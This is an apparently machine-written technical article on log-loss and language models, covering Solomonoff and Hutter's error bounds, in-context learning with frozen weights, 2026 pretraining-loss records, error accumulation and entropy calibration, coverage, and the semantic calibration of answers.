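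Ray Solomonoff applied this idea in 1964 to the largest class for which it makes sense, all the distributions that a computer program can calculate. In the version given by *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (Hutter, 2000), a distribution μ receives a weight of roughly 2 to the power of −K(μ), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so simpler distributions get larger weights. If μ generates the data, the expected total squared error is at most ½ ln 2 × K(μ), up to an additive constant that depends on the programming language. If the shortest program for μ is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 347 plus that constant.

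Solomonoff proved that bound in 1978, but it leaves a gap when the predictor has to name the next symbol and we count its mistakes. Hutter's example is a predictor that knows μ and errs at step n with a probability of about 1/n², while the mixture errs with a probability of about 1/n. The squared differences have a finite sum, so Solomonoff's bound allows this. Yet the informed predictor makes finitely many errors in expectation and the mixture infinitely many. Hutter proved that this cannot happen. For binary sequences, if H is the total expected KL divergence and E the expected number of errors of an informed predictor that always names the likelier symbol, then a mixture that also names the symbol it considers likelier makes fewer than

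E + H + √(4EH + H²)

errors. With H = 6.9 and an informed predictor that errs 100,000 times in a million symbols, the mixture makes at most about 1,700 additional errors.

Hutter illustrates the difference between probabilities and guesses with a betting game. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with two black and four white, and chooses between them by a fixed rule. Each round costs $3 and a correct guess of the colour pays $5, so a player profits only if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. A player who knows the rule and always names the likelier colour is wrong a third of the time and gains 33 cents per round on average. If she instead names black at random with its true probability, she is wrong four times in nine and loses 22 cents per round on average, although her probabilities are perfect. If she knows only that the rule is one of 1,000 she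 considers equally likely, she can do almost as well by naming the likelier colour under a Bayesian mixture of those rules. By Hutter's bound with H = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, her expected total profit is positive after at most 2,280 rounds.

These results depend on μ being in the class. Dawid showed in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster who learns each outcome must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. This is not evidence that she will be calibrated, because her probabilities give no weight to sources outside her class.

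### What a model with frozen weights keeps of the guarantee

Developers normally freeze a language model's weights at release. Whether any of these bounds still applies depends on how well the best member of the class predicts, which sequence the loss covers, whether the predictor keeps learning, and whether its predictions can be computed.

The bounds compare a mixture with its members, so they are useful only if some member predicts well. Solomonoff's class is broad enough to make this easy to satisfy, but the regret bound grows with the length of the good predictor's description. If the best description of how people write takes a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, the bound is 5.5 billion nats. Spread over ten trillion tokens of training text, that is a negligible 0.00055 nats per token, but over a conversation of a million tokens it is 5,500 nats per token, which is too large to be informative.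 A model can learn quickly within a conversation only if its earlier training has already given good predictors high weight.

Log loss also measures only predictions on the sequence that occurred. Two predictors that assigned the same probabilities to every past symbol have the same loss, even if they would disagree completely about a question that has not yet come up. Bayesian updating therefore leaves their relative weights at the prior values. When a user asks an unusual question on which such predictors disagree, a low loss on earlier text gives no assurance about the answer. Some cautious imitation learners request help whenever plausible predictors disagree, but ordinary language models output probabilities without requesting help.

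Freezing a predictor most obviously threatens one condition of the log-loss guarantee, which is that the predictor keeps updating. Take an equally weighted mixture of two predictors of a coin, one that always gives heads 90% and one that always gives it 10%. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, a mixture that updates its weights soon puts most of its weight on the better predictor, and its total loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than 0.69 nats. A mixture with its weights frozen at half and half always gives heads 50%. It loses an average of 0.37 nats more per flip than the better predictor, or 368 nats over a thousand flips.

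A language model with frozen weights can still adapt its forecasts to the context, unlike the frozen mixture. Suppose its training sequences come from many sources, with source i supplying a share wᵢ of them. Since log-loss is proper, the forecasts with the lowest expected loss are this mixture's forecasts given everything earlier in the sequence. Those forecasts shift towards whichever source fits the context. A network trained to the minimum expected loss would therefore update its forecasts in the same way as it processes the sequence, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

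Experiments on small, controlled problems support this. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks, including the transformers used in most language models, on sequences from randomly chosen sources. In one family of sources, each bit depended on a variable number of preceding bits. An exact Bayesian mixture is practical to compute for this family, and the best networks nearly matched it. The researchers also trained networks on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. Larger networks did better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictor exactly, so nobody can measure how close the networks came to it.

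Large language models also adapt to data unlike their training text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of images and speech recordings. With its weights frozen, Chinchilla reduced the images to 43% of their original size and the speech to 16%. PNG, which is designed for images, reduced them to 59%, and FLAC, which is designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30%. These percentages exclude the size of the model, but they are still good evidence of online learning, because a predictor that had only memorised the statistics of English would do badly on pixels.

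The class that a network's in-context learning covers depends on its training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems, in which the network sees some inputs and outputs and predicts the next output. When the training data contained few distinct problems, the network behaved like a Bayesian who believed that no other problems existed, and it failed on new ones. Above a certain number of problems, it began to behave like a Bayesian who considered every linear relationship possible. The word "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, refers to this departure from the mixture over the training problems.

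Commercial-scale language models only approximate a mixture. If the order of some observations doesn't matter, a true mixture's forecast for the next one must equal its average forecast for a later one, averaged over continuations it generates itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that large language models violate this condition. The exact bound of ln(1/w) therefore isn't guaranteed for them. If a model gives every sequence at least e⁻ᵃ times the mixture's probability, its regret is at most a + ln(1/w), but nobody has proven a value of a for any real model.

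Even perfect in-context learning would not carry over to the next conversation. An online learner incurs the extra log loss of identifying the right predictor only once, while a model that starts each conversation afresh incurs it every time. With 1,000 equally weighted predictors, the bound on this extra loss over a million separate conversations is 6.9 million nats in total, even if the same predictor is best in all of them.

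Computational limits apply to all predictors, whether or not their weights are frozen. As Hutter notes, the universal mixture is not computable, although a program that ran forever could approach its values. A transformer also does a limited amount of computation per token, so it can't match a class member that factors huge numbers, however much text it has processed.

### The 2026 pretraining-loss records

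Developers mostly use log-loss in a simpler way, freezing the model and reporting its average loss on text kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the log-perplexity OpenAI published in November 2026 uses natural logarithms, so the figures are in nats. GPT-4's 0.91 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 40% for the correct token, and a recent model's 0.76 to about 47%. Used as compressors, the two models would reduce a thousand tokens of OpenAI's code to about 164 and 137 bytes.

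Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the published record of losses, which covers 13 base models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats per token a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and METR's range is four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

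The curve doesn't show what caused the acceleration. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a smaller extent to automation. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the accumulated research at once. This fits the long flat stretch before the drop. Mowshowitz reports a concern that part of the shape is an artefact of measurement, since the held-out set is small and OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer produces 10% fewer tokens for the same text, a model that predicts the text equally well has an 11% higher loss per token.

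Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's data and tokenizer, so its result of 0.819 is directly comparable, and it is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Anthropic published a curve on December 4, 2026, but measured it on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

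A pretraining-loss curve measures how well successive base models predict one collection of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. How well loss predicts success at tasks is therefore a separate question from how well a model predicts text.

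The curve also doesn't show whether a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 comes from better calibration, more information about the next token, or both. Recalibration reduced the loss by less than 0.34% in the public models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, whereas this fall is 16%. If OpenAI's models resemble those, nearly all of the improvement comes from more information about the next token.

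Rare, serious errors also barely change the average loss. If a model gives a probability of 0.001 to something that happens once in every 10,000 tokens, this adds only 0.0007 nats per token to its loss, about a third of the tiny difference between GPT-4o and o3.

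## From single tokens to long texts

A model can predict each next token of human text very well and still write poor long texts. In training, it sees only contexts that people wrote, but when it generates text, it adds each new token to the context and is soon continuing mostly its own output. One odd token can create a context unlike anything in the training data, and a low log-loss on human text guarantees almost nothing about the model's predictions there. Researchers call the resulting decline error accumulation or exposure bias.

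### How the excess loss adds up

By the chain rule, the KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the expected KL divergences of its tokens, with every context taken from human text. An excess loss of ε nats per token therefore adds up to εT nats over T tokens. With ε = 0.01, this is 1 nat for 100 tokens and 10 nats for 1,000. At 10 nats, the model assigns a typical human text about 1/22,000 of its true probability.

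Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, describe how a model with a small excess log-loss per token can still generate bad long texts. For example, a model might predict perfectly except that before each token it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to uniformly random tokens. It has a 37% chance of generating 1,000 tokens without switching, so it gives every human text of that length at least 37% of its true probability. Its excess log-loss is therefore at most about 1 nat in total, or 0.001 nats per token, which is too little to notice. But 63% of the 1,000-token texts it generates switch to random tokens before they end.

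On human text, this model's next-token probabilities are also within about 0.1 percentage points of the true ones, so it is almost perfectly calibrated there. This calibration doesn't prevent the failure, because the failure happens in contexts that human text doesn't contain.

### Entropy calibration

A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log-loss on human text. This entropy is the model's average log-loss on its own output. If it is higher than the log-loss on human text, the model's texts are more random than human ones, and if it is lower, they are too predictable.

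Full next-token calibration makes a model's average entropy equal its average log-loss when both are averaged over human contexts. Entropy calibration is harder to achieve because it takes the entropy over contexts the model wrote itself. Suppose the switching model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a log-loss of 3 nats per token on human text. By its thousandth token, its entropy averages about 7.9 nats, because most of its texts have become random and each random token has an entropy of 10.8 nats.

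Braverman and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long texts, equivalent to 3.2 and 4.1 nats per token. Three other models of the time showed the same pattern, with the smallest increase from 28.1 to 34.7.

Entropy calibration doesn't guarantee good text. A model that samples every token from the overall token frequencies is entropy calibrated but writes nonsense. Still, a model whose entropy keeps rising as it writes is not reproducing human text, since the entropy of human text stays roughly constant.

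To bound the difference between the two quantities, Braverman and colleagues use a form of Pinsker's inequality. If a function of a text lies between 0 and B, its averages over human and generated texts differ by at most B√(2 KL). They apply this to the log-loss of the whole text, after mixing in a little of the uniform distribution so that no text has a tiny probability. For a vocabulary of M tokens, the maximum log-loss is then roughly T ln M. The KL divergence is about εT, so dividing by T bounds the difference per token at roughly

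√(2εT) × ln M

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* summarises the result as a deviation of up to ε + √(εt) at step t. For ε = 0.01 and t = 100, that is 0.01 + √1 = 1.01. This summary shows how the deviation can grow with t but omits constant factors, including ln M. With M = 50,000, the bound above is about 15 nats per token, which rules out nothing because even uniformly random tokens have an entropy of only 10.8 nats.

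The switching model reaches a large fraction of the maximum entropy with an excess log-loss of only 1/T nats per token, so no general bound could be much tighter. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses the bound to explain how an accurate model can be badly miscalibrated over long texts.

### Larger models drift at a similar rate

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* tested whether the problem disappears as models improve, using base models from four families with about half a billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and wrote up to 1,024 more. For the stories and programs, it also received the original prompt or problem. The study used 5,000 examples per dataset and compared the entropy at each step with the log-loss on the human continuation.

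The log-loss stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the models' own texts kept rising. On Wikipedia and stories, entropy rose about as fast for large models as for small ones, but on code it rose more slowly for larger models.

In samples from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, passages with an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token read like ordinary encyclopedia text. Passages below 1 nat were repetitive, like one long list of invented storms, or copied the training data word for word. Passages above about 5 nats were incoherent, and one at 7.6 nats was a jumble of symbols and fragments of web code.

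The researchers explain the slow improvement with a simplified model of rare tokens. Training consists of m independent draws from a vocabulary in which the token of rank i has probability proportional to 1/i^α. The language model then generates tokens with the same frequencies as in its training data. If it generates a token that appeared only once in training, it derails, and its entropy is higher by a constant C from then on.

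Suppose a text has a chance d of derailing at each step, and derailing adds C to the entropy of each later step. While dt is small, the chance of having derailed by step t is about dt, so the expected entropy at that step rises by about dtC. Over T tokens, the excess entropy adds up to about dCT²/2, so a text twice as long has about four times as much.

The remaining question is how fast d falls as the training data grow. Tokens that occur exactly once in m draws mostly have probabilities around 1/m. Since the probability at rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, these tokens have ranks around m^(1/α), and there are roughly that many of them. The model generates each with probability 1/m, so d is proportional to

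m^(1/α) / m = m^(1/α − 1)

Ten times as much data cuts d by a bit more than half when α = 1.5, but by only about 19% when α = 1.1, because a larger dataset keeps introducing new rare tokens. Real language models don't derail at every rare word, but the researchers suggest that rare facts, names and ideas follow a similar pattern.

The next table compares the exponents this model predicts with those the researchers fitted to calibration error as a function of model size. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are model families from Meta.

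| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.10 means that cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times the scale. The datasets fall in the predicted order, but there are only three, and two have similar values of α. The prediction is also about the amount of training data, while the fits use the number of parameters. All the Pythia models trained on the same text, so the simplified model doesn't directly apply, at least to them.

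On human text, the Pythia models' probabilities for their top next-token predictions were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, but their entropy still rose as they generated text.

### What truncated sampling costs

Developers usually control the drift by changing the probabilities before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Lowering the temperature below 1 keeps every token but shifts probability towards the likely ones.

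All of these make the next-token probabilities worse if they were right to begin with. At a temperature of 0.8, for example, probabilities of 70% and 30% become 74% and 26%. The lower temperature may bring the entropy of long texts down to the right level, but only by making the model overconfident about each token.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* reports this trade-off for temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. Each reduction lowered the entropy of generated text and raised the log-loss on human text. Models of different sizes needed similar temperatures to make the two equal, which fits the finding that these models drift at similar rates. Instruction tuning also usually lowered entropy and raised log-loss.

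A higher log-loss on human text also means less diversity, because the model gives too little probability to some of the things people write. Top-k sampling is an extreme case, since it gives every excluded token a probability of 0 and its log-loss is therefore infinite if one of them occurs. Users who want one readable answer may not mind less diversity, but it matters more when someone samples many answers to a hard problem or generates training data for another model.

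### Calibrating entropy without raising log-loss

In principle, the trade-off is avoidable. Braverman and colleagues adjust the temperature of whole texts instead of single tokens. They replace the probability q(y) of a text y with

q_a(y) = q(y)^(1+a) / Z

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and choose a to minimise the log-loss on human text. The derivative of that log-loss with respect to a is

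(average of −ln q on human texts) − (average of −ln q on texts from q_a)

At the minimum this is zero. Since −ln q_a is (1 + a) times −ln q plus a constant, the averages of −ln q_a are also equal, which is entropy calibration. Minimizing over a can't raise the log-loss, because a = 0 gives the original model. This is the same local optimality that calibrates single tokens, applied to a remapping of whole texts.

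Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible text. Adjusting one token at a time is no substitute. Suppose a text begins with A or B, each with probability 50%. After A the rest is certain, while after B there are 100 equally likely continuations. Lowering the temperature of the first token to 0.8 leaves A at 50%, because A and B are equally likely. Lowering the temperature of the whole text to 0.8 raises A to 76%, because the one text that begins with A is much more probable than any text that begins with B.

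To get the right answer token by token, one has to know how much entropy follows each choice. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* therefore makes the adjusted probability of a token proportional to

exp[(1 + a) ln q(token) − a × (entropy of the rest of the text after that token)]

In the example, the entropy is 0 after A and ln 100 ≈ 4.6 after B. With a = 0.25, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.8, the formula again gives A a probability of 76%.

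The proof assumes that a learning procedure can predict this future entropy with an average error of at most δ. The algorithm works backwards from the last token. At each position, it chooses the value of a that minimises log-loss, then samples continuations and trains predictors of future entropy for the previous position. If the algorithm finds each a to within a tolerance of η, the resulting model's entropy differs from its log-loss by at most about 2δ + (1 + a)η nats per token, and its log-loss on human text is no higher than the original model's.

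The algorithm runs in polynomial time but is far from practical. It needs a separate predictor for each vocabulary token at each position, or 50 million predictors for 1,000-token texts and a 50,000-token vocabulary. No one has shown how accurately a large network can predict future entropy, either. The theorem does establish that log-loss itself doesn't require developers to choose between stable and diverse text.

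### When the true distribution is in the class

If the class of models contains the true distribution, enough training data eliminates error accumulation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves this for imitation learning, where a program learns to act like an expert from recordings of the expert's actions. Language modelling is a special case in which the experts are the people who wrote the text and each action is a token.

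The older analysis of imitation learning counts mistakes per step. If a program errs at a fraction e of T steps, it makes about eT mistakes, and each may cause errors at every later step. The total error can then grow as eT². Foster and colleagues instead ask how likely the program is to depart from the expert anywhere in the sequence.

Suppose first that the expert always acts the same way in a given situation. The program and the expert have the same history until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether the program follows the expert's path, as in training, or its own, as in use, so the change of path adds no error.

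Human text is random, so the general result uses a distance between whole distributions, the squared Hellinger distance:

D² = Σ (√p(y) − √q(y))²

where the sum runs over whole texts y. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no text in common. If the class has K models, including the true one, and training picks the model with the lowest log-loss on n independent texts, then with probability at least 1 − δ

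D² ≤ 2 ln(K/δ) / n

The bound on D doesn't depend on the length of the texts. With 1,000 models, 10,000 texts and δ = 1%, D² is at most 0.0023 and D at most 0.048. The average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of texts that pass a coherence check, then differs by at most 4.8 percentage points between human and generated texts.

This doesn't contradict the switching model example. That model's log-loss is only 0.001 nats per token too high, but this adds up to about 1 nat per text. After 20 training texts, the true model's total log-loss is about 20 nats lower, so training would select the true model. Longer texts create more opportunity for error, but they make up for this by containing more evidence for telling models apart.

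The argument requires the same parameters at every position, as in a transformer. If each of T positions had its own 1,000 candidates, ln K would be T ln 1,000, and the bound would depend on length again. Foster and colleagues also trained programs to imitate experts at a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and performance did not worsen as the tasks got longer. In simplified experiments with transformers generating text, length again made little difference, although the results were less clear.

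### When the true distribution is not in the class

Developers cannot expect any model in the class they train to match the distribution of human text exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that without such a match, called realizability, minimising log-loss can select a model that is much worse at writing long texts than another model in the class.

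For example, suppose the class has two models. Model A is perfect on 99% of prompts but loses an extra 1 nat per token on the remaining 1%. Model B loses an extra 0.005 nats per token on every prompt. A's average excess loss is 0.01 nats per token, twice B's, so minimising log-loss selects B at any length. But A's squared distance from the truth, which can be at most 2, never exceeds 0.02, because A errs on only 1% of prompts. If B's errors are small and independent, its squared distance at 1,000 tokens is about 1.4, so its long texts are easy to tell from human ones.

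Rohatgi and colleagues measure this with an approximation factor, the largest possible ratio of the chosen model's squared distance to that of the best model in the class, given unlimited data. They prove that for log-loss this factor can grow in proportion to T. It can be infinite if some model in the class gives probability 0 to something that occurs.

Replacing log-loss with another loss doesn't remove this growth. In their construction, any method that fits the model one position at a time, including minimizing any sum of per-token losses, has a factor that grows at least linearly with T. However, the models in this construction share no parameters between positions, and the best one is extremely close to the truth, with a squared distance of 2⁻ᵀ. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a typical language model loses.

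The ρ-estimator, a method from the statistics literature, does keep the factor constant. It compares pairs of models by the ratio of the probabilities they give to whole texts, and converts each ratio to a number between −1 and 1, so a very large loss on one text counts for no more than 1. In the example, A would lose the comparison on 1% of texts and win on most of the others. But the method has to find the model that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for a large network.

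Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether another efficient algorithm could succeed. They study a simplified class in which a fixed function turns the context into features and training chooses only the weights on those features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for this class can achieve a constant factor, or even one that grows as slowly as e^((ln T)^c) for a constant c below 1. With a vocabulary of two tokens, however, an efficient algorithm can reduce the factor from about T to T/K for any fixed K. The training data contain enough information to avoid error accumulation, but extracting it can take too much computation.

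### Coverage

Many uses of language models don't require every text to be good. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a developer generates N answers to a mathematics problem, checks them all and keeps a correct one. This works if the model gives correct answers enough probability that at least one is likely to appear among the N.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile:

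Cov_N = Pr(p(y) / q(y) ≥ N), for texts y drawn from p

This measure is the share of texts from the true distribution whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of at least N, so lower is better. Suppose a correct answer has a true probability of 10% and the model gives it 0.2%, which is 50 times too low. A thousand samples will still include it about 86% of the time. If the model underestimates its probability by a factor of a billion, a thousand samples will almost certainly miss it.

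A low KL divergence implies good coverage. Write r for the ratio p(y)/q(y). Since ln t ≤ t − 1, the quantity

ln r + 1/r − 1

is never negative. Averaged over texts from p, its first term is the KL divergence and its second is at most 1, so the whole average is at most the KL divergence. Whenever r ≥ N, the quantity is at least ln N − 1. Hence, for N greater than e,

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

The KL divergence here is for the whole text, so the bound weakens as texts get longer. With an excess of 0.01 nats per token and N = 1,000, the bound is 17% for 100 tokens and 169% for 1,000 tokens, and a bound above 100% is vacuous. Lowering it to 10% for 1,000 tokens would take an N of about 10⁴⁴. In general, the number of samples needed to satisfy the bound grows exponentially with length.

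The KL divergence can grow with text length even when the true distribution is in the class. Chen and colleagues give a simple class for which, after training on n texts of T tokens each, the divergence is at least T/(4n) with probability at least 25%.

But a large KL divergence can come from a few texts. Suppose one kind of answer occurs once in 10,000 cases. A training set of 1,000 examples has a 90% chance of including none. If it includes none, the model with the lowest training loss gives this kind of answer probability 0, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Coverage is still excellent, since the model misses only 0.01% of cases.

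Chen and colleagues prove that training on log-loss produces good coverage more generally. If a model assigns a fraction c of the n training texts probabilities that are N times too low, its total loss on those texts is about cn ln N nats higher than the true distribution's. It can't offset much of this on the other texts, because no model is likely to beat the true distribution by much on data drawn from it. Such a model would therefore have a higher training loss than the true distribution, and training would not select it. For simple classes with d parameters, the resulting bound on Cov_N is about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, and hardly depends on text length.

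The theorem assumes realizability and a model that exactly minimises the training loss. Chen and colleagues also analysed single-pass gradient descent, where coverage can worsen in proportion to text length because some prompts produce much larger updates than others. Limiting the size of each update removes the dependence on length in their simplified models.

Researchers tested the theory on a graph-reasoning task, where they could measure the KL divergence from the distribution that generated the data. KL divergence and cross-entropy fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse, which can happen because small gains on most texts can outweigh large losses on a few. They also measured how often at least one of N answers was correct. For small N, KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well. For large N, coverage predicted it better, and the saved version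 of the model with the lowest KL divergence was not the most successful one. When they varied the length of the texts, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to length, while coverage did not change.

A developer can't run the same comparison on ordinary text, because both quantities depend on the unknown true probabilities. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by log-loss alone may therefore discard the one that would do best with many samples.

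### Long stretches that pass limited tests

Cao and Vempala's December 2025 theorem avoids the growth of KL divergence by considering only small tests on k tokens of output, and it does not assume realizability. Rohatgi and colleagues compare whole distributions, which amounts to allowing every possible test, and they keep the class of models fixed.

The proof uses any test that distinguishes the model's text from human text to improve the model. Suppose the test's probability of outputting 1 is higher by a on the model's text than on human text. If we divide the text into blocks of k tokens, multiply the model's probability of each block on which the test outputs 1 by e⁻ᵃ, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, the log-loss falls by at least a²/(4k) nats per token. If the test is a small network, a slightly larger language model can include it and apply this correction.

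So if a slightly larger network can't reduce the log-loss by that much, no small test has an advantage of *a*. As with multicalibration, this condition fails at only a limited number of sizes, so a developer who picks a size at random from a wide enough range has at least a 90% chance of getting a model that passes. The required size grows with the size of the tests, the precision demanded and *k*, but not with the length of the document.

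A test with an advantage of 10 percentage points on 100-token stretches guarantees a loss reduction of only 0.000025 nats per token. Two models with the same reported loss could differ by that much, so a developer can't use the reported loss to check that the theorem's condition holds.

The theorem also has demanding assumptions. It covers recurrent networks, which process text step by step while updating an internal memory, but not transformers. It assumes that training finds a network with the lowest expected loss for its size, running time and memory, and nobody has shown that gradient descent does this. The tests must also be recurrent networks of limited size and running time.

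Each test also starts from a human-written prefix and reads only the next k tokens. Cao and Vempala present the theorem as an answer to accumulated error, and it does address that error for up to k tokens of the model's own output. Covering a 5,000-token answer would require a k of 5,000. The guarantee is also an average over human prefixes, so it doesn't protect against someone who searches for unusual ones.

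The biggest obstacle is running time. The construction tries every possible continuation of k tokens, and a vocabulary of just two tokens gives about 10³⁰ continuations of length 100. Long running times seem unavoidable for texts such as prime factorisations, which are easy to check but hard to write from left to right. Cao and Vempala expect that less time will be enough for distributions with more convenient structure. They do not settle how much training text the method would need.

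## Calibration of whole answers, before and after post-training

A language model's next-token probabilities directly show how likely an answer is to be right only when the answer is a single token. For longer answers, confidence has to be estimated another way, and post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, can change it a great deal.

### Four sources of a confidence figure

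The probability of an answer token can measure a model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer, but not in an open-ended one, because an open-ended answer can be worded in several ways. If a model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20% to "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", the answer Paris has a total probability of 90%, although no single wording has more than 40%.

Measuring agreement among sampled answers avoids this problem. The software samples the model's answer to the same question many times and counts how often each answer appears, treating different wordings of an answer as the same.

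A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I'm 90% sure". Next-token calibration doesn't make such statements reliable. At best it means the model writes "90%" about as often as people do in similar contexts, and people's confidence in their own answers has little to do with how often the model is right.

Finally, a developer can train a probe, a separate predictor that uses the model's text or internal activations to estimate the chance that the answer is right. Training the probe requires answers already marked right or wrong.

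These figures can differ for the same answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has 100% agreement, even if it states only 60% confidence.

### Semantic calibration

To measure semantic calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues ask a model each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged, and group the answers by meaning. For short maths answers, a program extracts the final number or expression and compares it with the others. For trivia, they use a second language model to check whether two answers mean the same thing. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's confidence, and the model counts as right if that group matches the reference answer.

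If 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, 10 are Lyon and 5 are Marseille, the confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if the largest group of answers is correct for 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise for every other confidence level. Like a test of the top token alone, this test ignores how the model divides the remaining probability. Confidence measured from 50 samples is also only an estimate, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points when the true share is 70%.

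Pretraining never refers to meaning, so it isn't obvious why a base model would have this property. The explanation extends the link between calibration and local optimality from single tokens to whole answers. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every text in the largest group by 0.64, then rescaling the total to 1, lowers the confidence to 60% without changing the relative probabilities of different wordings. This reduces the average log-loss by 0.023 nats per answer, the KL divergence between 60% and 70%.

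More generally, take all the questions with semantic confidence c, on which the model is right a fraction a of the time. Multiplying the probability of every text in the largest group by e^τ changes the average log-loss by

ln(1 − c + c e^τ) − aτ

The first term comes from the rescaling, and the second from the reference answers in the largest group. The slope at τ = 0 is c − a. Since the expression is convex in τ, τ = 0 minimizes the loss if and only if c = a, which is calibration.

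### What the model has to know before it writes

A language model can't reweight whole answers directly, because it outputs only next-token probabilities. To get the same effect, it has to multiply each token's probability by

1 + (e^τ − 1) g

and rescale, where g is the probability that the answer will end up in the largest group if it continues with that token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the corrected probabilities if it has access to the original ones and to g. The correction is therefore easy for a model that can tell, as it writes, where its answer is heading.

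A model can easily predict its own answer to "What is the capital of France?" from the question alone, because it will almost certainly be Paris. The answer to a long algebra problem is harder to predict, because the opening words of a solution reveal little about the final number.

Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated on questions like its training data if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It doesn't have to be able to identify the right answer. Their prediction relies on the unproven assumption that pretraining leaves no easily learned correction.

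### Short answers and step-by-step reasoning

The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from Alibaba, Google, Mistral and Meta. The questions came from four sets: GSM8K (school maths problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). Five worked examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths, with step-by-step reasoning.

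Nearly all base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated on all four sets. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, and calibration error had no visible correlation with accuracy. A weak model can get most SimpleQA questions wrong and still be calibrated, as long as the disagreement among its sampled answers roughly matches how often it is wrong.

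With step-by-step reasoning, base models became poorly calibrated on maths and, surprisingly, were underconfident. This happens because semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, while accuracy depends only on whether that group is right. If each attempt at a problem has a 60% chance of reaching the correct number, and the failed attempts go wrong in different places and end with different numbers, the correct answer almost always forms the largest group. Over many such problems, confidence is about 60% and accuracy is close to 100%.

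The log-loss would fall if the model gave more probability to solutions that end in the winning answer. But to do that, it would have to predict the winning answer at the first token, and if it could, the reasoning would be unnecessary.

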